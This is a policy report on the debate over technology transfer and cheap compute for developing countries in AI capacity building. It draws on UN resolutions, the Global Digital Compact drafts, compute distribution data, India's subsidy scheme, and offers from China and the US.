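# Should international AI capacity building include technology transfer and concessional access to compute?

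## What is being asked for, and what have governments agreed?

AI capacity building means helping a country use, adapt, build and govern artificial intelligence, through skills, data, computing power, models and institutions. Developing countries and China want this help to include technology and affordable computing power as well as training and advice. The United States and other Western governments prefer voluntary partnerships, commercial terms and strong intellectual property protection.

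Most developing countries negotiate at the United Nations through the Group of 77 (G77), which often speaks jointly with China. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) says that talks on governing AI "must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", chiefly from developed countries. The group delivered the statement in January at the first consultations on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum.

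### The forms help can take

Technology transfer means passing on equipment, software, designs, licences or know-how so that the recipient can use and reproduce a technology. Concessional compute is processing power for training and running AI models, offered below the market price or on easier terms, as a grant, subsidy, soft loan or donated service. The two overlap in only one place, though diplomats often mention them together.

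| Form of help | Technology transfer? | Concessional compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and advice | Only where it passes on the know-how to build or adapt systems | No |
| Data sets | Hardly: data is an input to the technology | No |
| Compute credits (prepaid or donated time on a provider's cloud computers) | No | Yes |
| Subsidised local hardware | In part: the recipient gets machines but cannot make more of them | Yes |
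| Open-weight models (trained parameters that anyone can download and run) | In part: the recipient can run and adapt the model, but usually lacks the data and methods to rebuild it | No |
| Licences and know-how | Yes | No |

These forms of help differ in what remains when the help ends. When compute credits run out, the country keeps whatever its people learned or built with them. Hardware remains, but it ages quickly and needs power and staff. An open-weight model also remains, but it is of little use to a ministry without the compute to run it.

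The G77 has asked for most of the items in the table. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) to a preparatory session of the Dialogue in May, the group asked for better access to data, computing resources, foundational models and digital public goods, on "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" terms. In a second statement of the same title (2026), delivered at the Dialogue itself in Geneva in July, it added that capacity building should go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations. The group did not name a price, a quantity of compute or a particular technology in either statement, which makes its request hard to fulfil, though easy to support.

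### Two resolutions, one formula

Governments had agreed on much of the common language two years earlier, in two UN General Assembly resolutions. The United States led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024. China led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July. Both passed by consensus, and neither is binding. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution, and the Chinese one had over 140 sponsors and American support.

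| Subject | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Urgently mobilizing means of implementation such as technology transfer on mutually agreed terms" | "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", particularly by developed countries |
| Finance | "technical assistance and financing to developing countries"; no sum | "to increase financing and technical assistance to developing countries"; no sum |
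| Compute | Helping countries "harness data and compute resources" | No mention; only "access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills" |
| Business environment | "an inclusive enabling environment at all levels" | "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Intellectual property | "appropriate safeguards to respect intellectual property rights" | Equal opportunities "while respecting intellectual property rights" |

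The American resolution is, if anything, more generous than the Chinese one, which does not press harder on technology transfer. It mentions compute, which the Chinese text does not. Its wording is also stronger. In the American resolution, adopted in March, the General Assembly "calls upon" states to mobilise technology and finance, while in the Chinese one, adopted in July, it only "encourages" them to do so, which is the weaker term in UN usage.

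China contributed the line on a non-discriminatory business environment, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, drew on it the day the resolution was adopted. He criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. In the same remarks, ABC News reported, Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role. The two powers competed for leadership and disagreed about restrictions on China, but they agreed on the terms for passing technology to poorer countries, since both used the same phrase.

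### How the wording moved in the Global Digital Compact

Negotiators discussed the same issues in more detail for the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted in September 2024. The UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, published in April 2024, mentioned technology transfer three times. Two of the mentions had no conditions attached. The other, in a passage on the laws and policies that attract investment, referred to "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms".

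By May, the UN's *Global Digital Compact Rev.1* (2024) had dropped the word "voluntary". Apparently in exchange, it now included "on mutually agreed terms" in all three places.

The drafts don't show who made each edit, so attributing the changes is partly inference. The US position is clear, because its delegations have for years attached a standing explanation to UN resolutions saying that they read every reference to technology transfer as voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. The G77's influence is easiest to see in the passages on money. In June, the second revision of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) added a sentence near the top saying that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". "Means of implementation" is UN shorthand for finance, technology and training, and the G77 was still asking for "adequate, predictable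 and accessible financial resources" in its statement of May 2026.

The sentence stayed in the draft for about two weeks. On 11 July the negotiators circulated the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) under a silence procedure, by which a text passes unless a delegation objects before a deadline. They had replaced the sentence with a new guiding principle that governments would "enhance partnerships" to provide developing countries with finance, capacity building and, once again, technology on mutually agreed terms. Developing countries gained this principle, but without the earlier adjectives that might have given it some content. Delegations objected, and the talks ran on into September.

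The funding proposals fared worse than those on technology. In the zero draft, the UN proposed a Global Fund for AI that would open in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions. One of its purposes was to provide compute for applying existing AI models to local data, which takes much less capacity than training new ones. The May draft kept the fund and its target but removed that limit on the compute. Divided evenly among the G77's 134 members, the money would have come to roughly $750,000 each. Even at that size, the fund was left out of the final Compact. Leaders instead promised to work together on affordable compute for developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options". By July 2026 the G77 was using the same phrase and asking governments to put those options into operation.

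### What "mutually agreed" and "voluntary" commit a state to

Under "mutually agreed terms", owners transfer technology only on conditions they accept. Companies own most of the technology in question, so a government that agrees to this wording is promising to encourage deals between other parties. It could do a lot to help, such as subsidising licences or sharing the results of publicly funded research, but if it did nothing, nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

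American negotiators care about the word "voluntary" because of trade history. Washington has long accused China of making foreign firms enter joint ventures and share technology with their Chinese partners as a condition of market access. Both sides sign such a contract, so they have formally agreed its terms, but the complaint is that the foreign firm had no real choice. Without "voluntary", a host government has more room to argue that such conditions are legitimate, though neither wording would let a state simply take the technology.

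In May 2026 the G77 proposed a third wording, calling for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms". This would somewhat favor countries seeking technology, because they could object that terms were unfair even if the owner had offered them and a recipient had accepted them. The proposal remains a negotiating position, and the agreed language is still that of 2024.

The wording reflects an older argument about intellectual property. Owners say that a firm will invest less, or keep its best work at home, if it expects governments to force it to share. They add that a compulsory licence doesn't transfer know-how, because a court cannot order anyone to teach. Much of what a company knows about training a large model is held by its engineers, and it reaches another country only when both sides are willing. This second point is probably stronger for AI than for medicines, where most of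 the argument took place. Governments can override a drug patent with a compulsory licence, but AI developers protect their most valuable methods mainly as trade secrets, for which world trade rules offer no comparable tool.

Critics answer that voluntary terms let owners decide who gets access, and that owners decide on commercial grounds. A supplier gains little from licensing to a country that cannot pay, and may lose out if the licensee later becomes a competitor.

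World trade law provides a partial test of these claims. Since 1995, Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, has required developed members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. The aim is to help those countries build "a sound and viable technological base". The duty falls on governments, and the technology's owners can still refuse to transfer it. Since 2003, developed members have also had to report on their efforts every year.

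The results are poor. For a 2008 study, the researcher Suerie Moon examined the reports that governments had filed between 1999 and 2007. She counted 292 programmes, of which only about a fifth involved technology transfer aimed specifically at WTO members that are least developed countries. Some governments had reported irregularly or not at all. The treaty article does not define technology transfer or set a measure of success, so a donor could list ordinary aid projects and consider the duty met.

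Critics see this as good evidence that soft duties produce relabelling. It does not show that compulsion would have worked better, because Article 66.2 never compelled an owner to do anything. Another TRIPS provision is a closer test. The least developed members need not apply most of the agreement's intellectual property rules until July 2034, so their firms may lawfully copy a good deal at home, yet few of these countries have built technology industries as a result. Small markets and a shortage of engineers complicate the comparison, but it suggests that the owners are right about know-how, and that legal permission to copy does little by itself to build an industry. Article 66.2 also covers only the poorest countries, which excludes India, Nigeria and Pakistan, all prominent in the AI debate.

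### The AI summits

Governments have also discussed access at a separate series of AI summits, with similar results. The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England focused on the danger from the most advanced models, and participants welcomed AI capacity in developing countries only in passing. In Seoul in May 2024, participants named inclusivity as an aim alongside safety and innovation. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 listed wider access among its main priorities, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

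The New Delhi summit of February 2026 came closest to the developing countries' agenda, with a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The charter is voluntary, and governments only "take note" of it in the summit's declaration. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that this phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval.

### The UN debate of September 2026

Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five mentions four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Few of them asked for technology transfer as such. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Of these, only Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman,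 called for technology transfer by name, together with skills and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa also brought up its minerals. Both governments seem to be hinting at an exchange in which they could offer their minerals.

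Other speakers cared more about who makes decisions about AI. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported from Reuters. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Developing countries also don't all want the same rules. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued against any regulation of AI in advance.

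The United States has hardened its position since 2024. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later Kratsios warned the same body that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington instead offers partnership among free-market economies. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, calls this "innovation sovereignty" and contrasts it with attempts to own every layer of the technology at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

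The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted that China does not object to international oversight within the UN. China also shares a platform with the G77, but some campaigners still count it among the suppliers of AI. In a joint statement in July 2026, two civil society coalitions wrote that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate global AI systems, as quoted in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

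Several governments and some people in the industry now want to slow the development of the most advanced models for safety reasons. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan takes those calls seriously, but that a slowdown must not become a way for a few countries or companies to control access to the technology. This concern hardly appeared in the 2024 texts.

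## What do poorer countries lack, and would cheap compute supply it?

Poorer countries host very little of the world's AI compute, however researchers count it. How much this matters is less clear, because a developer in Nairobi can rent a chip located in Virginia.

### Where the compute is

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, first mapped where cloud customers could rent Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI work. It covered six large American and Chinese cloud companies. In October 2023 they offered services in 187 regions, each a group of data centres near a named city, and 101 of those regions had GPUs. China and the United States hosted 49 of the regions with GPUs, and 28 other countries hosted the other 52.

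The team called countries with chips suited to developing new models "Compute North". "Compute South" countries had older chips, better suited to running existing models, and "Compute Desert" countries had neither. Africa's only GPU region was in South Africa, and it offered a chip from 2017.

The team counted cloud regions because cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret, and it left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. A country can be a "desert" by this measure without being short of AI. Belgium and Norway had no GPU region in 2023, but their firms can afford to rent from a neighbour.

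A later Oxford count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries, 24 of which were equipped for training. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts the number of countries at 32 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* and says more than 150 have none.

The newest estimate of computing power itself is from October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and India. The Chinese share is the least certain, because customs records are a poor guide to smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. An older Epoch AI count of known clusters, from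 May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in that data as lower bounds.

Ownership of compute is as concentrated as its location. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so even a data centre in São Paulo may belong to an American firm. New data centres will probably not spread compute much more widely, because *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of the leading firms' projected capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific.

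None of these counts shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers use many of the largest systems remotely. A country can therefore use a good deal of compute without hosting any.

### What governments ask for

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, calls for an "Africa-centric, development-focused" approach and treats compute as one need alongside data, skills and research. In the Africa Declaration on AI, signed in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a $60 billion fund drawing on public, private and philanthropic money.

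India's government argues that compute should be a public good. It wants any start-up or university to be able to use shared chips, data sets and models, much as they can use the country's digital identity and payment systems. It made this case at the New Delhi summit and has built such a shared facility at home.

Brazil talks more about power. It made using AI to reduce inequality a priority of its 2024 G20 presidency, and that September President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly that AI was producing a "true oligopoly of knowledge". When Brazil hosted the BRICS summit in July 2025, the leaders said that AI governance should address "the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South".

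At a UN-backed summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, asked for a way to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A small country might get that power through a contract, without owning any chips.

Some scholars doubt that access of any kind solves the problem, and in their view free technology can do harm because it is free. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (2025) links the phrase "AI colonialism" to the researchers Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane, and uses it to describe the Global South supplying data and labour while the gains stay in the North. In a 2020 essay on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, Birhane argued that imported systems carry foreign assumptions and crowd out local products. Gebru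 has described investors telling small African-language translation firms to give up after Meta announced a model covering their languages.

Others want more technology transfer than any government has proposed. The sociologist Michael Kwet, who writes about "digital colonialism", would phase out intellectual property in software and put infrastructure under common ownership. The *Joint statement* (2026) from two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, calls for a "Global South-led AI paradigm". These critics all dislike dependence, but they would respond differently to a donor, and cloud credits would satisfy hardly any of them. Birhane's argument counts against importing finished systems, but much less against giving a local university the machines to build its own.

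### The UN's plan for a minimum

The most detailed official proposal started with the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In September 2024 it recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", along with a network of centres to share training, expertise and compute. Governments left the fund out of the Global Digital Compact, but Guterres brought it back in July 2025 in the UN paper *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The paper sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

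| Tier | Typical compute | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Very limited, with unstable power and connections | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government | The same |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized clusters | Development banks and public–private partnerships begin to help |
| 3: AI-enabled | National platforms plus advanced cloud services | The same, with more private capital |
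| 4: AI developers | Enough at home to train large models | Mostly private equity and debt |

A country leaves tier 0 when it has enough skills, compute, data and reusable models to run pilot projects, along with a national strategy and some international collaboration. Guterres calls this a "minimum irreducible" capacity. Many countries are far from having it. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

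The compute in this package is modest. For tiers 0 and 1, Guterres suggests "a minimal local compute capacity supplemented by cloud-based solutions", since returns there are too low to attract private investors. The local part would keep sensitive data in the country and let officials, students and start-ups experiment, while the cloud would handle larger jobs. This compute would not give a government much influence over foreign AI companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states can more easily impose their rules on AI compute they host, but that applies to the machines on which companies develop and run their models, not to a university cluster.

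### What the money would buy

The proposed fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the target in the first draft of the Compact, and would move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. An even split among them would give each only about $11 million to $33 million. Guterres plans for a smaller group but doesn't say how small.

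To convert this into compute, the table assumes that a chip costs $50,000 installed, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, or $3 an hour to rent. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). The table also assumes that countries spend everything on compute, though they should not.

| Fund and number of countries | Money per country | Chips bought and installed | Or chips rented non-stop for three years |
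|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 92 countries | $11 million | 220 | 140 |
| $3 billion, 92 countries | $33 million | 650 | 410 |
| $1 billion, 30 countries | $33 million | 670 | 420 |
| $3 billion, 30 countries | $100 million | 2,000 | 1,270 |

A few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model to a local language and run it for a health ministry, but not to train a leading model, for which companies use tens of thousands or more. If the fund spent its full $3 billion on hardware, it would buy about 60,000 chips. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the fund would add about a third of one percent. It could give poorer countries a minimum level of compute, as intended, but it would not noticeably narrow the gap with richer ones.

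Raising even this much looks difficult. One suggestion is that technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, participating companies would need to handle $2 trillion to $10 trillion in transactions a year. Guterres cites the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments such as France's made that charge compulsory. If donations are voluntary, each company has a reason to wait for the others to give.

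By late 2026 the fund apparently had no money. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that Guterres promised in July to present recommendations for it "soon", but in November allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal. He leaves office at the end of December. The network has made more progress. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres, though a nomination requires little commitment.

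The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That sum equals the lower end of the UN target but seems to be separate from it. The United Nations noted that several recent announcements like that of Africa's $60 billion fund had not clearly identified where the money would come from. Even if the African fund materialised and covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from it.

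### Is price what holds countries back?

Individual developers in poorer countries often lack compute. In 2024 the UN Development Programme published survey results from Zindi, an African network of data scientists, showing that only about 5% of Africa's AI practitioners had the compute they needed. A GPU cost the equivalent of 75% of annual income per head in Kenya, making it roughly thirty times as expensive relative to income as in Germany. The survey relied on practitioners' own reports, but the comparison of GPU prices with incomes is hard to dispute.

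The high burden comes from low incomes, since compute costs about the same everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differed by only 12% to 20%, because most of that cost is hardware, which sells at a world price. Building a data centre at home therefore won't make compute much cheaper, but a subsidy would, whether the chips are at home or abroad.

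India has tried this on a large scale. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, private companies supply the chips and the state pays up to 40% of the bill for start-ups, universities, students and public bodies. By late 2025 the scheme listed about 38,000 chips at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. Even if customers used every chip around the clock, the subsidy would cost about $160 million a year, while buying that many chips at $50,000 each would cost almost $2 billion.

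The largest early allocation, 4,096 H100s, went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. That is about six times as many as a vulnerable country could buy with its share of a $3 billion fund. Sarvam used the chips to train language models from scratch, and in February 2026 it presented two of them, the larger with 105 billion parameters. So price had been a real obstacle for Sarvam, and removing it led to new models. It is less clear how well the scheme has worked overall, because officials announce the number of chips on offer more readily than the hours that customers use.

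India also had engineers who knew how to train a model, data-centre companies willing to invest, and a home market large enough to justify the effort. A subsidy on rented chips does not supply these, and it does little in a country where nobody rents out chips and few people would know how to use them.

Africa's best-known new facility fits the same pattern. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, said it would install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and later another 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. These five countries are among the continent's largest economies, and none is a least developed country. Investors will evidently put AI chips in Africa, but they start where customers and reliable infrastructure already exist. This supports Guterres's view that the market alone will not reach tier 0.

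Sceptics object that donated hardware ends up idle. A $50,000 chip that lasts five years costs $10,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. At $3 an hour, the same money would rent a chip for about 3,300 hours, or 38% of the year. The owner's power and staff costs push the break-even point closer to half the year. A university should therefore own chips only if it will use them more than that, and one that trains a model twice a year should rent.

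Donated machines can work if someone plans for them. After the Texas Advanced Computing Center retired its Ranger supercomputer in 2013, it sent part of it to South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, which split the racks into small clusters for universities in the region and trained people to run them. The machine was already five years old and used a lot of electricity for what it could do. There is little systematic data on how much such clusters are used, so the objection that donated machines go unused rests largely on anecdote. The objection is sound when hardware is shipped without staff or a power budget, but it is a weak argument against providing compute in general.

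Most national grids can supply enough electricity for the minimum package, since a cluster of 650 chips draws around one megawatt with cooling. Reliability is harder, because frequent outages mean paying for batteries or diesel. Power becomes a serious constraint for countries that hope to host large data centres and sell compute abroad, but Lokshin finds that even there, buyers care less about cheap energy than about stable regulation, enforceable data rules and power contracts they can trust.

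A lack of skills and data probably holds the poorest countries back more than either price or power. Compute goes to waste without engineers, who take years to train and can leave. Language data is scarce too. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica. Compute can help with this only after someone has collected and checked text and speech in those languages.

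Poorer countries may also lack demand for advanced compute. An expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that "very few" cloud customers anywhere do groundbreaking AI development, and that those few determine where the best chips go. A third of humanity is still offline. Some of the clearest gains from AI also need little local compute. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that AI monitoring of fisheries in Kiribati has helped recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing.

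However, these constraints don't have to be addressed in a fixed order. Machine learning is a practical skill, and people who are trained first and given compute later have nothing to practise on, so they tend to learn it badly or emigrate. A small amount of compute is therefore part of the training, which is the best argument for providing it even in the poorest countries.

Countries could keep the chips in use by sharing them. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Ten countries that each need a cluster for a few weeks a year could fill one between them and share the engineers who run it. They would first have to agree on which country hosts it and whether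 the others' health and tax records may cross the border.

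## What do China, the United States, donors and companies offer?

Each supplier offers only part of the minimum package that Guterres described, usually the part it can most easily spare. China has plenty of engineers who can teach but too few chips for its own companies, while American firms have chips and want to sell them.

| Offer | What the recipient gets | Who pays | Main condition | What stays if the supplier leaves | Delivered by late 2026 |
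|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Training, application centres, weather warnings | China; the recipient repays any loans | Few published | Skills, and equipment bought on credit | Workshops, several data centres |
| US exports programme | Packages running from chips to applications | The buyer, sometimes with US finance | No Chinese partners or models | Whatever the contract grants | 33 approved packages, few signed deals |
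| Western aid | Research grants, laboratories, data sets | Taxpayers and foundations | The donor's priorities | Data, skills, laboratories | Useful but small projects |
| Companies | Credits, subscriptions, data centres | The company at first, then the customer | Use of the company's platform | Skills, and work that can move elsewhere | Large sales, mostly in richer countries |
| Open-weight models | A model to run and adapt | The developer for training, the user for running | A licence, often a permissive one | The model | Wide use, including local-language versions |

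### China's plans and deliveries

In September 2024, soon after resolution 78/311, China's foreign minister announced the country's first plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, at the UN (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). The plan has ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. On infrastructure, Wang said only that China was "ready to work with other countries". He did not mention technology transfer or computing power, and his only promise with a number and a deadline was to hold ten workshops by the end of 2025.

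The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, comes closer to what the G77 wants. It calls for more data centres, computing power and clean electricity, and for support to the Global South. But the plan lists what all governments should do and doesn't say how much China would supply.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. China would also develop AI application centres with six regional bodies, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and enable 30 countries to use its MAZU weather-warning system.

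The training averages seven or eight places a year per G77 member. Xi did not specify a compute quota or a sum of money, or say whether the centres would have their own computers. MAZU is a finished application, so it gives a country better forecasts without teaching anyone to build such a system. It could still be more useful than a small GPU cluster to a country with frequent floods.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Brazil, Russia and Cuba among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organisation could eventually pool compute for its members, but Xi did not promise it any chips.

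China has delivered more hardware through ordinary loans. In 2019 Kenya agreed to a data centre and smart-city project at Konza, worth about $170 million, which Huawei would build with Chinese finance. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan, and President Macky Sall ordered officials to move government data there from servers abroad. These centres store data and run public services, which gives a state more control over its records, but they were not designed to train AI models.

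The loans are not always cheap either. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, found in 2021 that the average Chinese development loan carried 4.2% interest, compared with 1.1% for a typical loan from a Western donor. If Huawei left, the borrower would keep the building and the machines but would still have to repay the loan.

AI chips are harder for China to supply. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but she withdrew the statement a day later. The US government had just warned companies against using those chips anywhere in the world. Scarcity probably limits China's supply as much as American pressure does. A US official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China.

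### From American donations to American sales

President Joe Biden's administration asked companies to donate. In September 2024 it launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Together the partners pledged more than $100 million for compute credits, access to models, training and local data sets. The companies decided what to give, and the partners do not seem to have published a full account of the credits they delivered. The US Agency for International Development was a natural channel for such work until the Trump administration closed it in July 2025.

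President Donald Trump shifted US policy from donations to sales. A July 2025 executive order led to the American AI Exports Program. Its stated aim, quoted by CyberScoop, is to "secure our continued technological dominance". The Commerce Department now calls the program the American SI Exports Program because the administration prefers the term "Super Intelligence".

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies form a consortium and propose a package with five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. American diplomats then present approved packages to foreign buyers. Approved packages may also get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance, but approval does not guarantee a licence or a loan. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American. The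 Department of Commerce will not approve a consortium that has Chinese partners or uses Chinese open-weight models. Training for the buyer's workforce is an optional part of the application.

One provision could pass on some know-how by allowing a leading company from the buyer's country, in exceptional cases, to supply the largest share of the hardware, or the models, in a package for its home market. India has companies that could do this, but most of the least developed countries do not.

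Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The US Commerce Department approved the first 33 packages in November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The department was due to open a second phase on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal.

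Buyers pay for the packages, though the US government may lend them money. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists new financing programmes at the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies. The Treasury is also starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI, and the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers through its Tech Prosperity Corps. The volunteers and the World Bank fund look most like capacity building, but the White House announced no budget for either.

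Trump presented several deals after the ASEAN summit in November 2026. Brunei plans to award a data-centre contract to the American firm Vertiv, and nearly $1 billion of the spending would go to US vendors. A US consortium will help Malaysia's government build a sovereign AI cloud, and Washington has offered $50 million towards it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump unveils $22b of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* (2026). The Philippines agreed to use American technology in its own sovereign cloud. Stan (2026) pointed out in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the technology deals are intentions or offers rather than signed contracts.

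The $50 million for Malaysia is the only clear subsidy among these three. It came in the same week as a rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their chips, so a Malaysian ministry may find it easier to rent from an American firm than to buy chips itself.

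Washington may also subsidise data centres in poorer countries. Two federal agencies are considering subsidies for American companies to build them in El Salvador, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Eyes Aid for Data Centers in El Salvador and Turkey* (2026). Trump had vowed a month earlier not to let American companies build data centres abroad, according to Knox's *Trump administration begins backtracking on no data centers abroad pledge* (2026), so the subsidies would contradict him. The money would go to the companies, so Salvadoran universities and start-ups would get concessional compute only if the agencies required the companies to reserve some for them at a lower price.

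### Does buying American make a country sovereign?

American officials respond to the demand for technology transfer by defining independence differently. According to the White House, Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "Real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology". He advised countries to seek strategic autonomy and quick adoption instead of full self-sufficiency, and said they could keep sensitive data within their borders while using American systems.

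Much of this is sensible. Almost no country can make its own advanced chips, and a health ministry that waits for a domestic industry may wait for decades. A poor country that spends its small budget on an inferior local model could end up with less control over its public services, because they would work badly.

The word "owning" is the weak point, because a government can own servers but usually rents access to the best American models, and the supplier can end that access. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. The case involved email and office software, but a ministry that runs its clinics on a rented AI model would face the same risk. A contract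 with a long notice period and a right to move data and software elsewhere would reduce that risk, and these terms may be worth more to a small country than having its cloud labelled "sovereign".

Another criticism is that the programme may change very little. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should treat it as economic statecraft, rather than simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, leads one of the 33 consortia, but says its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries. Brunei, one of Asia's richest countries per head, could also have bought a data centre without help.

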